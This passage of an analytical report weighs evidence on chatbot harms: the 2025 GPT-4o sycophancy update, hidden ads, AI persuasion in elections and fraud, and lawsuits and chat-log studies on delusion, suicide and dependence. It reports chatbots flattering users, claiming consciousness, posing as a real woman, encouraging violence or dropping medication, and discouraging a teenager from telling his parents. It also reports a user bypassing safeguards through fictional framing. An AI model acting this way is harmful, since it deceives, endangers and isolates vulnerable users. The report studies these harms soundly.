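Sycophancy may also harm people by depriving them of a correction they would otherwise have had. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who leaned one way moved back towards the middle after an ordinary chat, compared with a control group, but showed no clear movement after a chat with a more sycophantic model.

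Users have trouble noticing any of this. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted the sycophantic chatbot more, rated its answers more highly and were more inclined to use it again. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices solving problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, and found that the novices were largely unaware of the difference. One participant blamed doing worse with the sycophantic chatbot on having asked uninformed questions. Another judged the less sycophantic chatbot unreliable after it said their mistaken theory was wrong.

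In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that many users found absurdly flattering, and it began withdrawing the update within days. The company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, which had made the model's answers overly supportive and insincere. In a longer explanation in May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that kept sycophancy in check.

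The update had done well in OpenAI's usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flattered people, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This is strong evidence that sycophancy reached ordinary users, though OpenAI did not say how many of them acted on the model's encouragement.

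### Advertisements inside the answer

A chatbot can also influence people by mentioning a product without saying that someone has paid for it. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested this with 179 participants, who carried out tasks with a chatbot. In most conditions, the chatbot worked advertisements into its replies. In the groups that saw advertisements, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Afterwards, 35% of all participants thought they could tell when a chatbot was advertising, 35% thought they could not, and 30% said it depended, for example on whether they had asked for a recommendation.

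The share of people who can spot an advertisement may be lower than the 35% who were confident that they could. The evidence about what people chose is much weaker. In their written comments, 39 participants said the chatbot had influenced them by giving them new perspectives, and people seemed to trust GPT-4o more than the older GPT-3.5. But a new perspective may be what a user wanted, and the comments do not show that anyone bought a product they would not have bought otherwise.

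### Which results show harm

The evidence is strongest for process harm. The farewell messages are the clearest case because they came from apps on the market. Gemini's cues and the unlabelled advertisements are also examples, but they don't show how often companies set up chatbots this way, only what a chatbot will do when someone does.

None of these experiments demonstrates outcome harm. The changed opinions and small payments in the Gemini experiments, and the extra seconds with Jessie, show only influence. Sabour and colleagues show that a chatbot can talk people into options that would hurt them if the options were real. Cheng and colleagues come closest to demonstrating outcome harm, because their participants had real quarrels with other people, and the harm might fall on a friend who never used the chatbot. Researchers could check for this harm by asking the participants a month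 later whether they had apologised, and asking the friends whether they were still on speaking terms.

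## Deliberate use against the public in elections and fraud

Campaigns and swindlers who use AI on the public do so outside experiments, and they are unlikely to publish their results. Fraud victims have usually lost money and may go to the police, so the evidence about fraud is mostly about losses. The effects of a political operation are harder to measure, because an election result has many other causes and voters don't file complaints when a chatbot changes their minds. Most of the evidence about politics therefore concerns what operators tried to do.

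### From a conversation to an election result

A voter has to receive a message before she can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take this two-step account from the political scientist John Zaller. They note that most experiments on AI test only acceptance, because researchers pay people to receive the message. Simon refers to the same gap when he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that a range of bottlenecks, starting with the difficulty of getting anyone's attention, will limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future. He expects them to limit good uses too, such as a health service trying to persuade people to stop smoking.

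A political candidate who offers voters a chatbot that argues her case may struggle to get them to use it. Chen and colleagues tried something similar in 2025, with an advertisement on Meta's social networks that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 102 (about one in 80) wrote at least one message to the chatbot, and 73 wrote at least two. A politician might do worse, because a university ran this ad and universities tend to get better responses to surveys than other organisations do.

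The effect also has to last until election day. In the team's first experiment, a chatbot immediately raised support for cheaper college tuition for immigrants without legal status by about 13 percentage points, but the effect had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. A video of a teacher making the same case was just as persuasive both times, which suggests the fading has little to do with AI.

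Opposing candidates can use the same kind of chatbot, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that competing views could limit the influence of any one source. They also argue that people have more to lose from being wrong in real life than in an experiment. This seems truer of a decision about a loan than of a vote, since a single vote almost never decides an election.

The people a candidate persuades also have to turn out, and the chatbots that Lin and colleagues tested in America did little to raise people's stated chance of voting. A voter who comes to dislike the candidate a little less may still vote for her opponent.

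### A 10-point shift across a whole electorate

Suppose the chatbot moves the people who talk with it by 10 points on a 100-point scale, close to the average in the AI Security Institute's experiment. Suppose also that 2% of voters talk with it, which is an invented figure, and that 40% of the effect remains on election day. The average shift across all voters is

$$10 \times 0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.08 \text{ points}$$

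Even 2% is a high estimate. If every voter in the state saw the $1 ad and responded at the same rate, only about 1.2% of them would start a conversation, including those who sent just one message.

No ordinary survey could detect a shift of 0.08 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers comparing this state with a similar one that had no chatbot would need to survey about 1.5 million people in each. This weakens Tadepalli's argument that effective AI persuasion would be visible by now. The lack of visible results is good evidence against very large effects, but small effects could be common without being noticed.

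Small effects can still matter when an election is close. Suppose the chatbot changed votes rather than opinions, and raised the candidate's share among the people it talked with by 10 percentage points, a gain that later shrank to 4. With six million voters, 120,000 would talk with it, and she would gain 4,800 votes. Lin and colleagues found a much smaller change in a presidential race, 2.1 points for Harris, which would gain her about 1,000 votes if it shrank by the same proportion. Either gain would have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, which George W. Bush won, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. But the weather or the layout of a ballot paper could also decide such a close race, and no campaign knows beforehand which races will be that close.

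Cheap automation also lets campaigns use AI in many more races. The American Prospect's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes campaigns using it for work that expensive staff used to do, such as personalising emails and deciding which audiences to target. Tech for Campaigns, which supports progressive candidates, claims that AI cut the time it spent drafting fundraising appeals by a third in 2024. The article suggests that such tools may spread from the tightest national races to those for state legislatures and school boards. A school board election may be decided by a few hundred votes, and its voters may hear little from the other side, so opposing messages would do less to counter AI persuasion there. However, most of these uses save time on familiar tactics, which doesn't necessarily make the appeals more persuasive.

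In their 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues warn that people increasingly rely on AI systems for political information, so anyone who gained control of such a system could quickly run a large persuasion campaign through it. Simon's first bottleneck, getting people's attention, would hardly apply because they already use the chatbot. The paper describes such a campaign as a possibility, not as something that has happened, and a company that tried it would have to keep its own staff and millions of users from noticing.

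### What a persuaded voter costs

The estimate that Simon cites, of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter against $100 for traditional methods, comes from the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. (Their preprint gives the upper figure as $74.) They divide the cost of reaching one person by the effect on that person:

$$\text{cost per persuaded voter} = \frac{\text{cost per person reached}}{\text{lasting effect per person reached}}$$

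An advertisement that costs 5 cents per viewer and persuades one viewer in 2,000 costs $100 per persuaded voter. The team recruited people for the chatbot in three ways.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from an ad on Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
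| Chatbot, users from an ad on Meta offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants from the survey platform Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot and the video ad did equally well in the experiment, but the researchers assumed that the chatbot would have 100 times the ad's effect in real life. Because people often ignore ads, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the ad's effect would remain outside a survey. The guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest guess, 1%, for the ad and assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its effect.

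With the median guess, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot's prices. The researchers chose the lowest guess because real campaigning often has minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about what persuades people. They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the chatbot, which is partly fair because someone who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But even against an ad that costs $100 per persuaded voter, the chatbot loses its advantage if it keeps less than about half of its laboratory effect with Prolific's users, or less than about three-quarters with unpaid users from Meta. The researchers found that people on Prolific engaged with the chatbot more readily than people on Meta.

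A "vote" in these estimates means one more person who supports the tuition policy five weeks later. Few people choose a governor on that issue alone, so an actual vote would probably cost more by either method.

Almost all of the chatbot's cost goes to getting people's attention. Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation, so a cheaper model would hardly lower the price per persuaded voter, which supports Simon's argument. However, a more persuasive model would lower it. The 5-point effect came from an experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that did no better than the video. In newer experiments by Chen and colleagues, later models raised support for the same policy by about 20 points instead of 13. If that effect faded at the same rate and the other costs stayed the same, each persuaded voter would cost roughly $31 to $47.

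A campaign could persuade only a limited number of voters at these prices. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough to yield 5,500 persuaded voters. The 2025 study estimates that showing the $1 ad to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000 of them. A month of YouTube ads would persuade 21,000, or nearly 300,000 using the median expert's guess. Chen and colleagues concluded at the time that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat of mass persuasion than existing methods, but that this could change as models improved and more people used them.

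### Influence operations and their audiences

A foreign government doesn't have to buy or build an audience if established news outlets publish its material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI reported in October 2026. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories under their names, which they tried to place in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The stories were convincing enough that legitimate outlets published some of them. But the number of stories doesn't show how many people read them or changed their minds.

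Audience figures for earlier operations are low. Bengio and colleagues report that AI developers' own investigations found little evidence that people widely shared the content. They also cite a finding that around 1% of social media content flagged as misleading is classified as AI-generated.

Both measures miss some cases. Developers can monitor only their own services, so they cannot see what an operator does with a freely available model on his own computer. The 1% excludes anything that nobody flagged or that nobody recognised as AI-generated. Machines also have trouble recognising such material. Ahmed and his colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracies, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even those they had made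 themselves.

AI-written propaganda may be no more persuasive than the older kind. In an experiment with 8,221 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points and real covert propaganda by 23. An operator who switched to AI for text of this kind would work faster and spend less on writers, but would not be much more persuasive.

In February 2026, nine months before the American midterm elections, Bengio and colleagues judged that real-world use of AI to influence people was "documented but not yet widespread". In the same passage they wrote, more cautiously, that there was limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective compared with human-made content. The cautious version is better supported, because the evidence could be missing either if manipulation is rare or if few people have measured it.

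### The midterm elections of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimates that campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) relies on the opinions of strategists and a few voters, which aren't enough to support its headline. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, thought the ads often failed because they were absurd. One showed leading figures of the American left in Greek armour, plotting inside a Trojan horse.

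Election results don't show whether an ad worked, because nobody knows how the candidate would have done without it. In the Republican Senate primary in Texas, an AI-generated ad supporting Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, showed his rival John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won. His campaign and its supporters then made several deepfakes of the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost. If AI ads had won votes at $100 each, $187 million would have won almost 1.9 million votes nationwide, and many of the candidates could still have lost.

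The ads are also weak evidence about the chatbots in the experiments. A person wrote or approved the Trojan horse script, AI supplied the pictures, and a cartoonist could have made the same joke without AI.

One voter KPBS interviewed remembered thinking an AI ad was obviously fake, but could not recall any details. That suggests the ad was forgettable, although people are often poor judges of what has influenced them. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, found none of the ads memorable either, but thought they were useful for reinforcing a campaign's existing themes. He expects AI ads to be indistinguishable from other ads by 2028, and expects campaigns to target them at individuals based on their online behaviour. The experiments on personalisation give some reason to doubt that this targeting would add much.

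Convincing fakes could do damage without persuading anyone. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported experts' fears that voters would begin to doubt genuine footage as well as fall for fakes. In a University of California San Diego survey cited by KPBS, about 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. The figure was 66% among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, although Republicans had benefited from most of the spending on AI ads. This concern does not show that deepfakes changed any votes.

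### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) provides official statistics on fraud, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It is the first in the series with a section on AI, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That section covers 22,364 complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million. The marketing news site PPC Land reports totals of 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses for all internet crime, so those that referred to AI made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

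The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints that referred to AI and $21,000 in complaints overall. This difference doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI-linked losses came from investment fraud, which is the costliest kind of internet crime with or without AI. The FBI puts total losses from investment fraud at $8.6 billion, so complaints linked only about 7% of them to AI.

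Older people don't seem to suffer an unusually large share of AI-linked losses. Based on figures from AARP, an American organisation for older people, those aged 60 and over accounted for about 39% of AI-linked losses ($352 million) and 37% of losses across all complaints ($7.7 billion).

According to iTnews, the FBI warned that the AI figures might be too low. Bengio and colleagues note that people and institutions often hesitate to report AI-driven fraud. But $893 million may also overstate the damage AI caused. A complaint might mention AI because the swindler was selling shares in a nonexistent AI company, for example, and some of the frauds would probably have succeeded without AI.

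### Cloned voices and patient conversations

The FBI's AI category combines several techniques. HSToday lists fake profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and convincing videos. AARP describes calls in which scammers use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in distress. Only some of these techniques rely much on the conversational skill that the persuasion experiments measured.

Suppose a woman gets a call in her grandson's voice saying that he has crashed a car and needs $9,000 at once, and she sends it. Paying would have been sensible if the call had been genuine, and she needed no argument to see that. The cloned voice only had to make her believe that her grandson was calling, and she paid because she cared about him. A criminal could do this without a language model by reading a script aloud through voice-cloning software.

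Suppose a widower exchanges messages for three months with a woman he met online, who then recommends an investment. The conversation matters much more here, because the swindler has to remember his late wife's name, ask about his knee, and wait until he trusts her before mentioning money. A language model could do all of that for hundreds of people at once, at any hour. If it did, AI would be doing the persuading, but it might instead have only translated the messages or produced her profile photograph.

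One of the best-documented cases is closer to the woman's than to the widower's. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues, including a senior executive. The harm and AI's part in it are clear, but the case is little evidence of how persuasive chatbots are, because the employee believed he was following instructions from his own company.

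Laboratory results suggest that criminals could deceive people with either cloned voices or AI-generated text. Bengio and colleagues cite one study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases, and another in which people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Combinations of video, audio and text appear to be easier to detect than text or audio alone. The text result matters for romance fraud because it removes one obstacle, the victim's suspicion that he is talking to a machine, but it doesn't show that he would fall in love or send money.

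The charity donation experiment showed that AI-written text can get people to give small sums of money. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate from outside the laboratory that consumers' complaints were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation when AI had written them. But most of those consumers were presumably honest, and persuading a company's complaints department is different from persuading a lonely man to hand over his savings. A closer test of trust-building fraud would have people exchange messages for several weeks with a stranger, either an AI or a human, who then asks for a harmless favour. Even that test would be limited, because agreeing to a favour is much easier than handing over a pension.

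The FBI's total doesn't separate impersonation from persuasion, and it probably undercounts persuasion more. A grandmother who phones her grandson the next day learns that he never called, and can work out that somebody copied his voice. The widower may learn that the woman was a fraud but not whether a person or a program wrote her messages, so he would report a romance or investment scam and have no reason to mention AI. The FBI recorded $929 million in losses to romance and confidence fraud in 2025, but that figure doesn't show how much of the scammers' writing AI did.

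### Why a changed vote is harder to count

A fraud leaves a bank transfer with a date and an amount, so it is clear what the victim lost. Investigators may not know whether the fraud would have worked without AI, but they know that there was a crime. Victims usually find out eventually, though some need to be told. HSToday reports that an FBI operation has notified more than 8,000 people whom cryptocurrency swindlers were defrauding, and has reduced losses by over $500 million.

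Unlike a fraud victim, a voter swayed by propaganda has no moment when she discovers the harm. Her ballot is secret, her reasons are mixed, and she may be glad, perhaps rightly, that she changed her mind. A stolen election would harm everyone who has to live under the winner, and no opinion survey could identify which of them a particular piece of propaganda had harmed.

This difference distorts any comparison between the two uses. Fraud has 22,364 complaints and a dollar total, while political influence has no count of victims. The lack of a count doesn't mean that no votes changed, and it doesn't make a large political effect more likely. The evidence for fraud includes real cases, harm that can be attributed to it, such as Arup's, and an incomplete measure of how common it is. The evidence for political influence includes strong laboratory effects and well-documented attempts, but no measure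 of how many votes changed. Researchers could partly measure this by persuading a campaign to withhold its messages from a random group of voters, though the Iranian operatives are unlikely to agree to such an experiment.

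## Delusion, self-harm and dependence among chatbot users

A suicide or a psychiatric crisis leaves more evidence than a changed vote does. Hospitals or police may have records, and because chatbots save conversations, there is often a log of what the person and the chatbot wrote to each other in the months beforehand. Several families have used such logs in lawsuits. A complaint gives only one side's account, so assessing a case also requires looking at the messages themselves, the company's response and any court decision.

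### Three early cases

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told them he was there to kill the Queen. Prosecutors suggested that his Replika companion chatbot, which he called Sarai, had encouraged him, and the messages support this. When he asked how he could reach the royal family, the chatbot replied that it was "not impossible" and that they had to find a way. The conversations probably didn't start his plan, though they may have strengthened it. He had joined Replika only about three weeks before his arrest, and prosecutors described earlier attempts to get a job that would bring him close to the royal family.

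Chail pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge who accepted that he had been psychotic sentenced him to nine years. The court had to decide how responsible Chail was but not how responsible the chatbot was, and Replika's maker was not a defendant. The case is good evidence that a chatbot encouraged a man with a delusional plan, but much weaker evidence that he would not have acted on the plan without the chatbot.

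Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III of Florida, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented characters, and had withdrawn from other people. The complaint quotes one of his last conversations, in which the chatbot asked him to come home to it as soon as possible. Garcia saw a darker meaning in a message that could otherwise be read as romantic, because he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Her defective design claim concerned what the company should have foreseen, so it didn't depend on whether the software had understood him.

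In May 2025 the judge refused the developers' request to dismiss the case. Mondaq reports that she let the claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead but left open whether a chatbot is a "product". At that stage a judge assumes the complaint's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim, so her ruling is not evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. The parties later settled before the court reached the merits, so the court will never rule on whether it did.

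Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They filed his conversations with ChatGPT as evidence. According to their complaint, he started using it for schoolwork in September 2024 and began telling it about suicidal thoughts that November. They say it encouraged him to think positively at first, but later gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him several times from talking to his parents and advised him against leaving a sign that he hoped his family would notice. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted.

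OpenAI cites the same conversations in its defence. It says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal for years before he used it, and that he got round its safeguards by saying his questions were about a fictional character. The company attributes the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT, in a passage of its court filing that Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes from NBC News.

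Both sides could be mostly right. A chatbot could refer a boy to a helpline 100 times and, in other messages, talk him out of telling his mother. A jury could also accept that Adam would have been suicidal without ChatGPT and still decide that he would have lived if it had behaved differently.

No jury has heard the case. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined it to 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' objection, and paused them all until a new judge took charge. According to Mondaq, the court has not resolved whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that the judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers nearly a year after the Raines sued.

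### What the later lawsuits add

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the plaintiffs' request to join the cases. The request discussed eight of the 12, and five of those eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, including two minors. In each case the plaintiffs blame the same features, including a memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, flattery and constant availability. They also state as fact that chatbots can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users, which a trial would have to establish.

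*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes another 13 complaints, filed on two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general, whose complaints share lawyers and some of their text. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. A state might prove that those claims were misleading without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Another suit concerns the collection of children's data. In a further suit, James Gates says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. That would be assistance with a crime rather than persuasion, and prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor measure of how many people have been harmed by a chatbot's influence.

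Two of the October suits differ in whether the user was already mentally ill. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account that he had no history of mental health problems, asked ChatGPT about Stoicism in January 2026 and died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT led him towards nihilism over three months, and that it alerted nobody when, 23 days before his death, he asked about ending his life. The plaintiff in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* had bipolar disorder and was already delusional, and he says ChatGPT deepened his delusions.

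If the Habibs are right about their son's health, existing illness explains less in his case than in the Californian's. But parents don't always know, and Adam Raine never told his parents that he was suicidal. The Habibs also say that police identified the AI conversations as a contributing factor. That would be an unusual independent finding, but it became public through the family, and the reasons for it are unclear. Even sympathetic accounts disagree about who brought up philosophy. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) says the chatbot led the Habibs' son into it "unprompted", whereas LBCI reports that he raised it himself after deciding to read Marcus Aurelius.

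Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after ChatGPT had affirmed his fear that she was plotting against him. Those conversations are at issue in both a state case, over whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case, over whether it contributed to his suicide (Daily Journal, 2026). In April 2026 a federal judge declined to delay the federal case to wait for the state one. If the state claim is correct, a chatbot's influence on its user contributed to someone else's death.

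The causal chain is shorter in some less famous cases. The parents of a 31-year-old woman in Seattle sued OpenAI in October 2026 after she died of an epileptic seizure. Her chat logs reportedly show that she asked ChatGPT about taking less of her medicine, which she felt slowed her thinking, and that it encouraged her and drew up a plan lasting several weeks. By the end she was taking none. Doctors know that stopping such medicine can bring on seizures, so the main uncertainty is whether she would have stopped without ChatGPT's encouragement.

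Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had begun having episodes of confusion, exchanged romantic messages with a chatbot made by Meta. The chatbot repeatedly told him it was a real woman and invited him to an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died of his injuries. The fall was an accident, but he would have had no reason to make the journey without the invitation. Telling a confused man that a program is a woman waiting for him would have been a serious process harm even if he had arrived safely.

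### Reading 391,562 messages

Lawyers choose which messages to quote in a lawsuit, whereas *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own account or their family's, had suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. The Stanford-led team found some of them through a survey and others through the Human Line Project, a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o, the model that received the flattering update in 2025.

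About half of the users discussed pseudoscientific theories of their own, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half discussed whether AI was conscious. One user tried to found a church. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious machines, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers wrote descriptions of 28 behaviours and used a version of Google's Gemini to label which ones appeared in each message. In a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time. Two researchers also read every message that Gemini had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 marked for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of the 133 marked for violent thoughts (62%).

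The chatbots claimed or implied that they were conscious or had feelings in 21.2% of their messages. In 37.5%, they told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, such as being worth billions of dollars. The paper gives the share of sycophantic messages as over 80% in one place and over 70% in another. Both figures are less alarming than they sound because the category includes restating what the user has just said, which good listeners also do and which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages.

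The table shows what the chatbots did in the few messages after a user expressed suicidal or violent thoughts. A chatbot could do more than one of these things.

| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One user wanted to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first and take revenge afterwards. The paper gives 33.3% as the figure for encouraging violence but 17% elsewhere, possibly a confusion with the figure for discouraging it. These percentages come from 69 and 82 messages, so if one or two people wrote most of them, the table mainly describes those people's conversations.

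Moore and colleagues also found that conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who intend to talk for a long time may be more likely to become romantic. The researchers say their data can't separate the two explanations.

The logs are valuable evidence of what happens when people use chatbots, and of how it happens. They show that widely used chatbots told delusional people, over thousands of messages, that they were geniuses or prophets. Because the messages are in order, the logs also show that after a user expressed romantic interest, chatbots became more likely to express it themselves and to claim consciousness.

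These logs can't show how often such harm occurs. The researchers looked for people who had come to harm, then excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every remaining user showed some. The 19 users might be most of the serious cases in the world or a tiny fraction. The sample also has no comparison group. If GPT-4o flattered people planning a kitchen just as often, flattery alone would not explain why these 19 became ill. The logs include few details of diagnosis or earlier health, and only four participants gave their age and sex.

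### What "AI psychosis" means

Newspapers call such cases "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations, disordered thought and delusions (false beliefs that a person keeps despite evidence against them). Most reported cases centre on delusions, so several psychiatrists have criticised the term. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which names a symptom without specifying the illness.

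The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might trigger delusions in people prone to psychosis. When he returned to the idea in August 2025, he had received many emails, mostly anecdotes, from users, relatives and journalists. He thought he was probably right and called for systematic research.

Psychiatrists are debating whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an illness that has already begun, or merely feature in delusions that would otherwise have been about something else. Machines have long featured in delusions. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Nobody concluded that the machines of the day had made those patients ill. Chatbots differ from these imaginary machines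 because they can reply, agreeing with a delusion and adding details to it.

A little arithmetic shows how agreement alone could strengthen a false belief. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that his neighbours are spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 9. He assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if they really are, so each time it agrees he doubles the odds. After seven conversations they are

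$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^7 \approx 14.2$$

or about 14 to 1, a probability of 93%. His arithmetic is sound, but his assumption is wrong. A chatbot that would agree either way has given him no evidence, and he should still be at 10%. Moore and colleagues cite simulations in which sycophancy leads to delusional beliefs. This kind of model explains how a healthy person might acquire a strange belief better than it explains why a psychotic person can't give one up.

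Case reports support more than one of the possibilities. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, reported treating 12 patients in 2025 who had psychotic symptoms tied to long chatbot use. Most were young adults with underlying vulnerabilities, which is consistent with chatbots worsening existing problems. Doctors at the same university described a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could talk to her dead brother through a chatbot. The Human Line Project says that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. That share may not hold for patients generally, because people who already have a diagnosis may be less inclined to blame a chatbot or to join a group that does.

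In a case published in a medical journal in 2025, a 60-year-old man consulted ChatGPT about giving up table salt, then ate sodium bromide instead for three months. He arrived at hospital paranoid and hallucinating, and stayed for three weeks. Bromide poisoning is a well-known cause of such symptoms, so the link between the diet and the illness is unusually firm. A list of people who became psychotic after using ChatGPT would include him alongside users who came to believe they were prophets, but he was not deluded when he talked to the chatbot, and nothing suggests that flattery influenced him.

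Health records are a more systematic source than news reports, which depend on who contacts a journalist. Moore and colleagues summarise a study by Olsen and colleagues, who searched a large sample of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. There may be many more, because the search could only find cases where the patient mentioned the chatbot and a doctor wrote it down. But a note that a patient talked to ChatGPT about her delusion doesn't show that the conversation made it worse.

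Hospital admissions are unlikely to show soon whether chatbots cause psychotic disorders. Roughly 27 of every 100,000 people develop one each year. At that rate, about 320,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would do so in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have told ChatGPT about it. A 1% rise would add about 3,200 cases across dozens of countries, too few for most hospitals to notice.

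### Trials of loneliness and dependence

Loneliness and dependence are common enough to study in randomised trials. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The participants and ChatGPT exchanged more than 300,000 messages.

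People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier at the end of the trial, depended on it more and socialised less with other people. But the researchers did not randomise how long people talked, and lonely people may have chosen to talk longer. Participants randomly assigned to discuss personal matters ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended conversations, but tended to be less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those randomly assigned to use voice seemed less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though the difference shrank among heavy users.

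The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether a month of ChatGPT makes people lonelier than a month without it.

Kirk and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, varied the chatbot's behaviour more precisely in trials with 3,532 people. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less relationship-seeking. Participants became most attached when the chatbot was moderately relationship-seeking. A month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health, though some still wanted to continue. This weakens the case for selling companionship as a remedy for loneliness, but it does not show that the chatbot harmed users.

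Other results are positive. De Freitas and colleagues, who recorded the clingy farewells of companion apps, found in separate experiments that talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person. They measured loneliness around the time of the conversation. A chatbot could make someone feel less lonely for an evening without their having any more friends at the end of the month.

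None of these trials recruited people in a psychiatric crisis, so they provide little evidence about the injuries in the lawsuits. Questionnaires on dependence also mostly measure a milder kind, such as missing the chatbot when it is unavailable, rather than a more serious kind, such as no longer seeing a doctor because of it.

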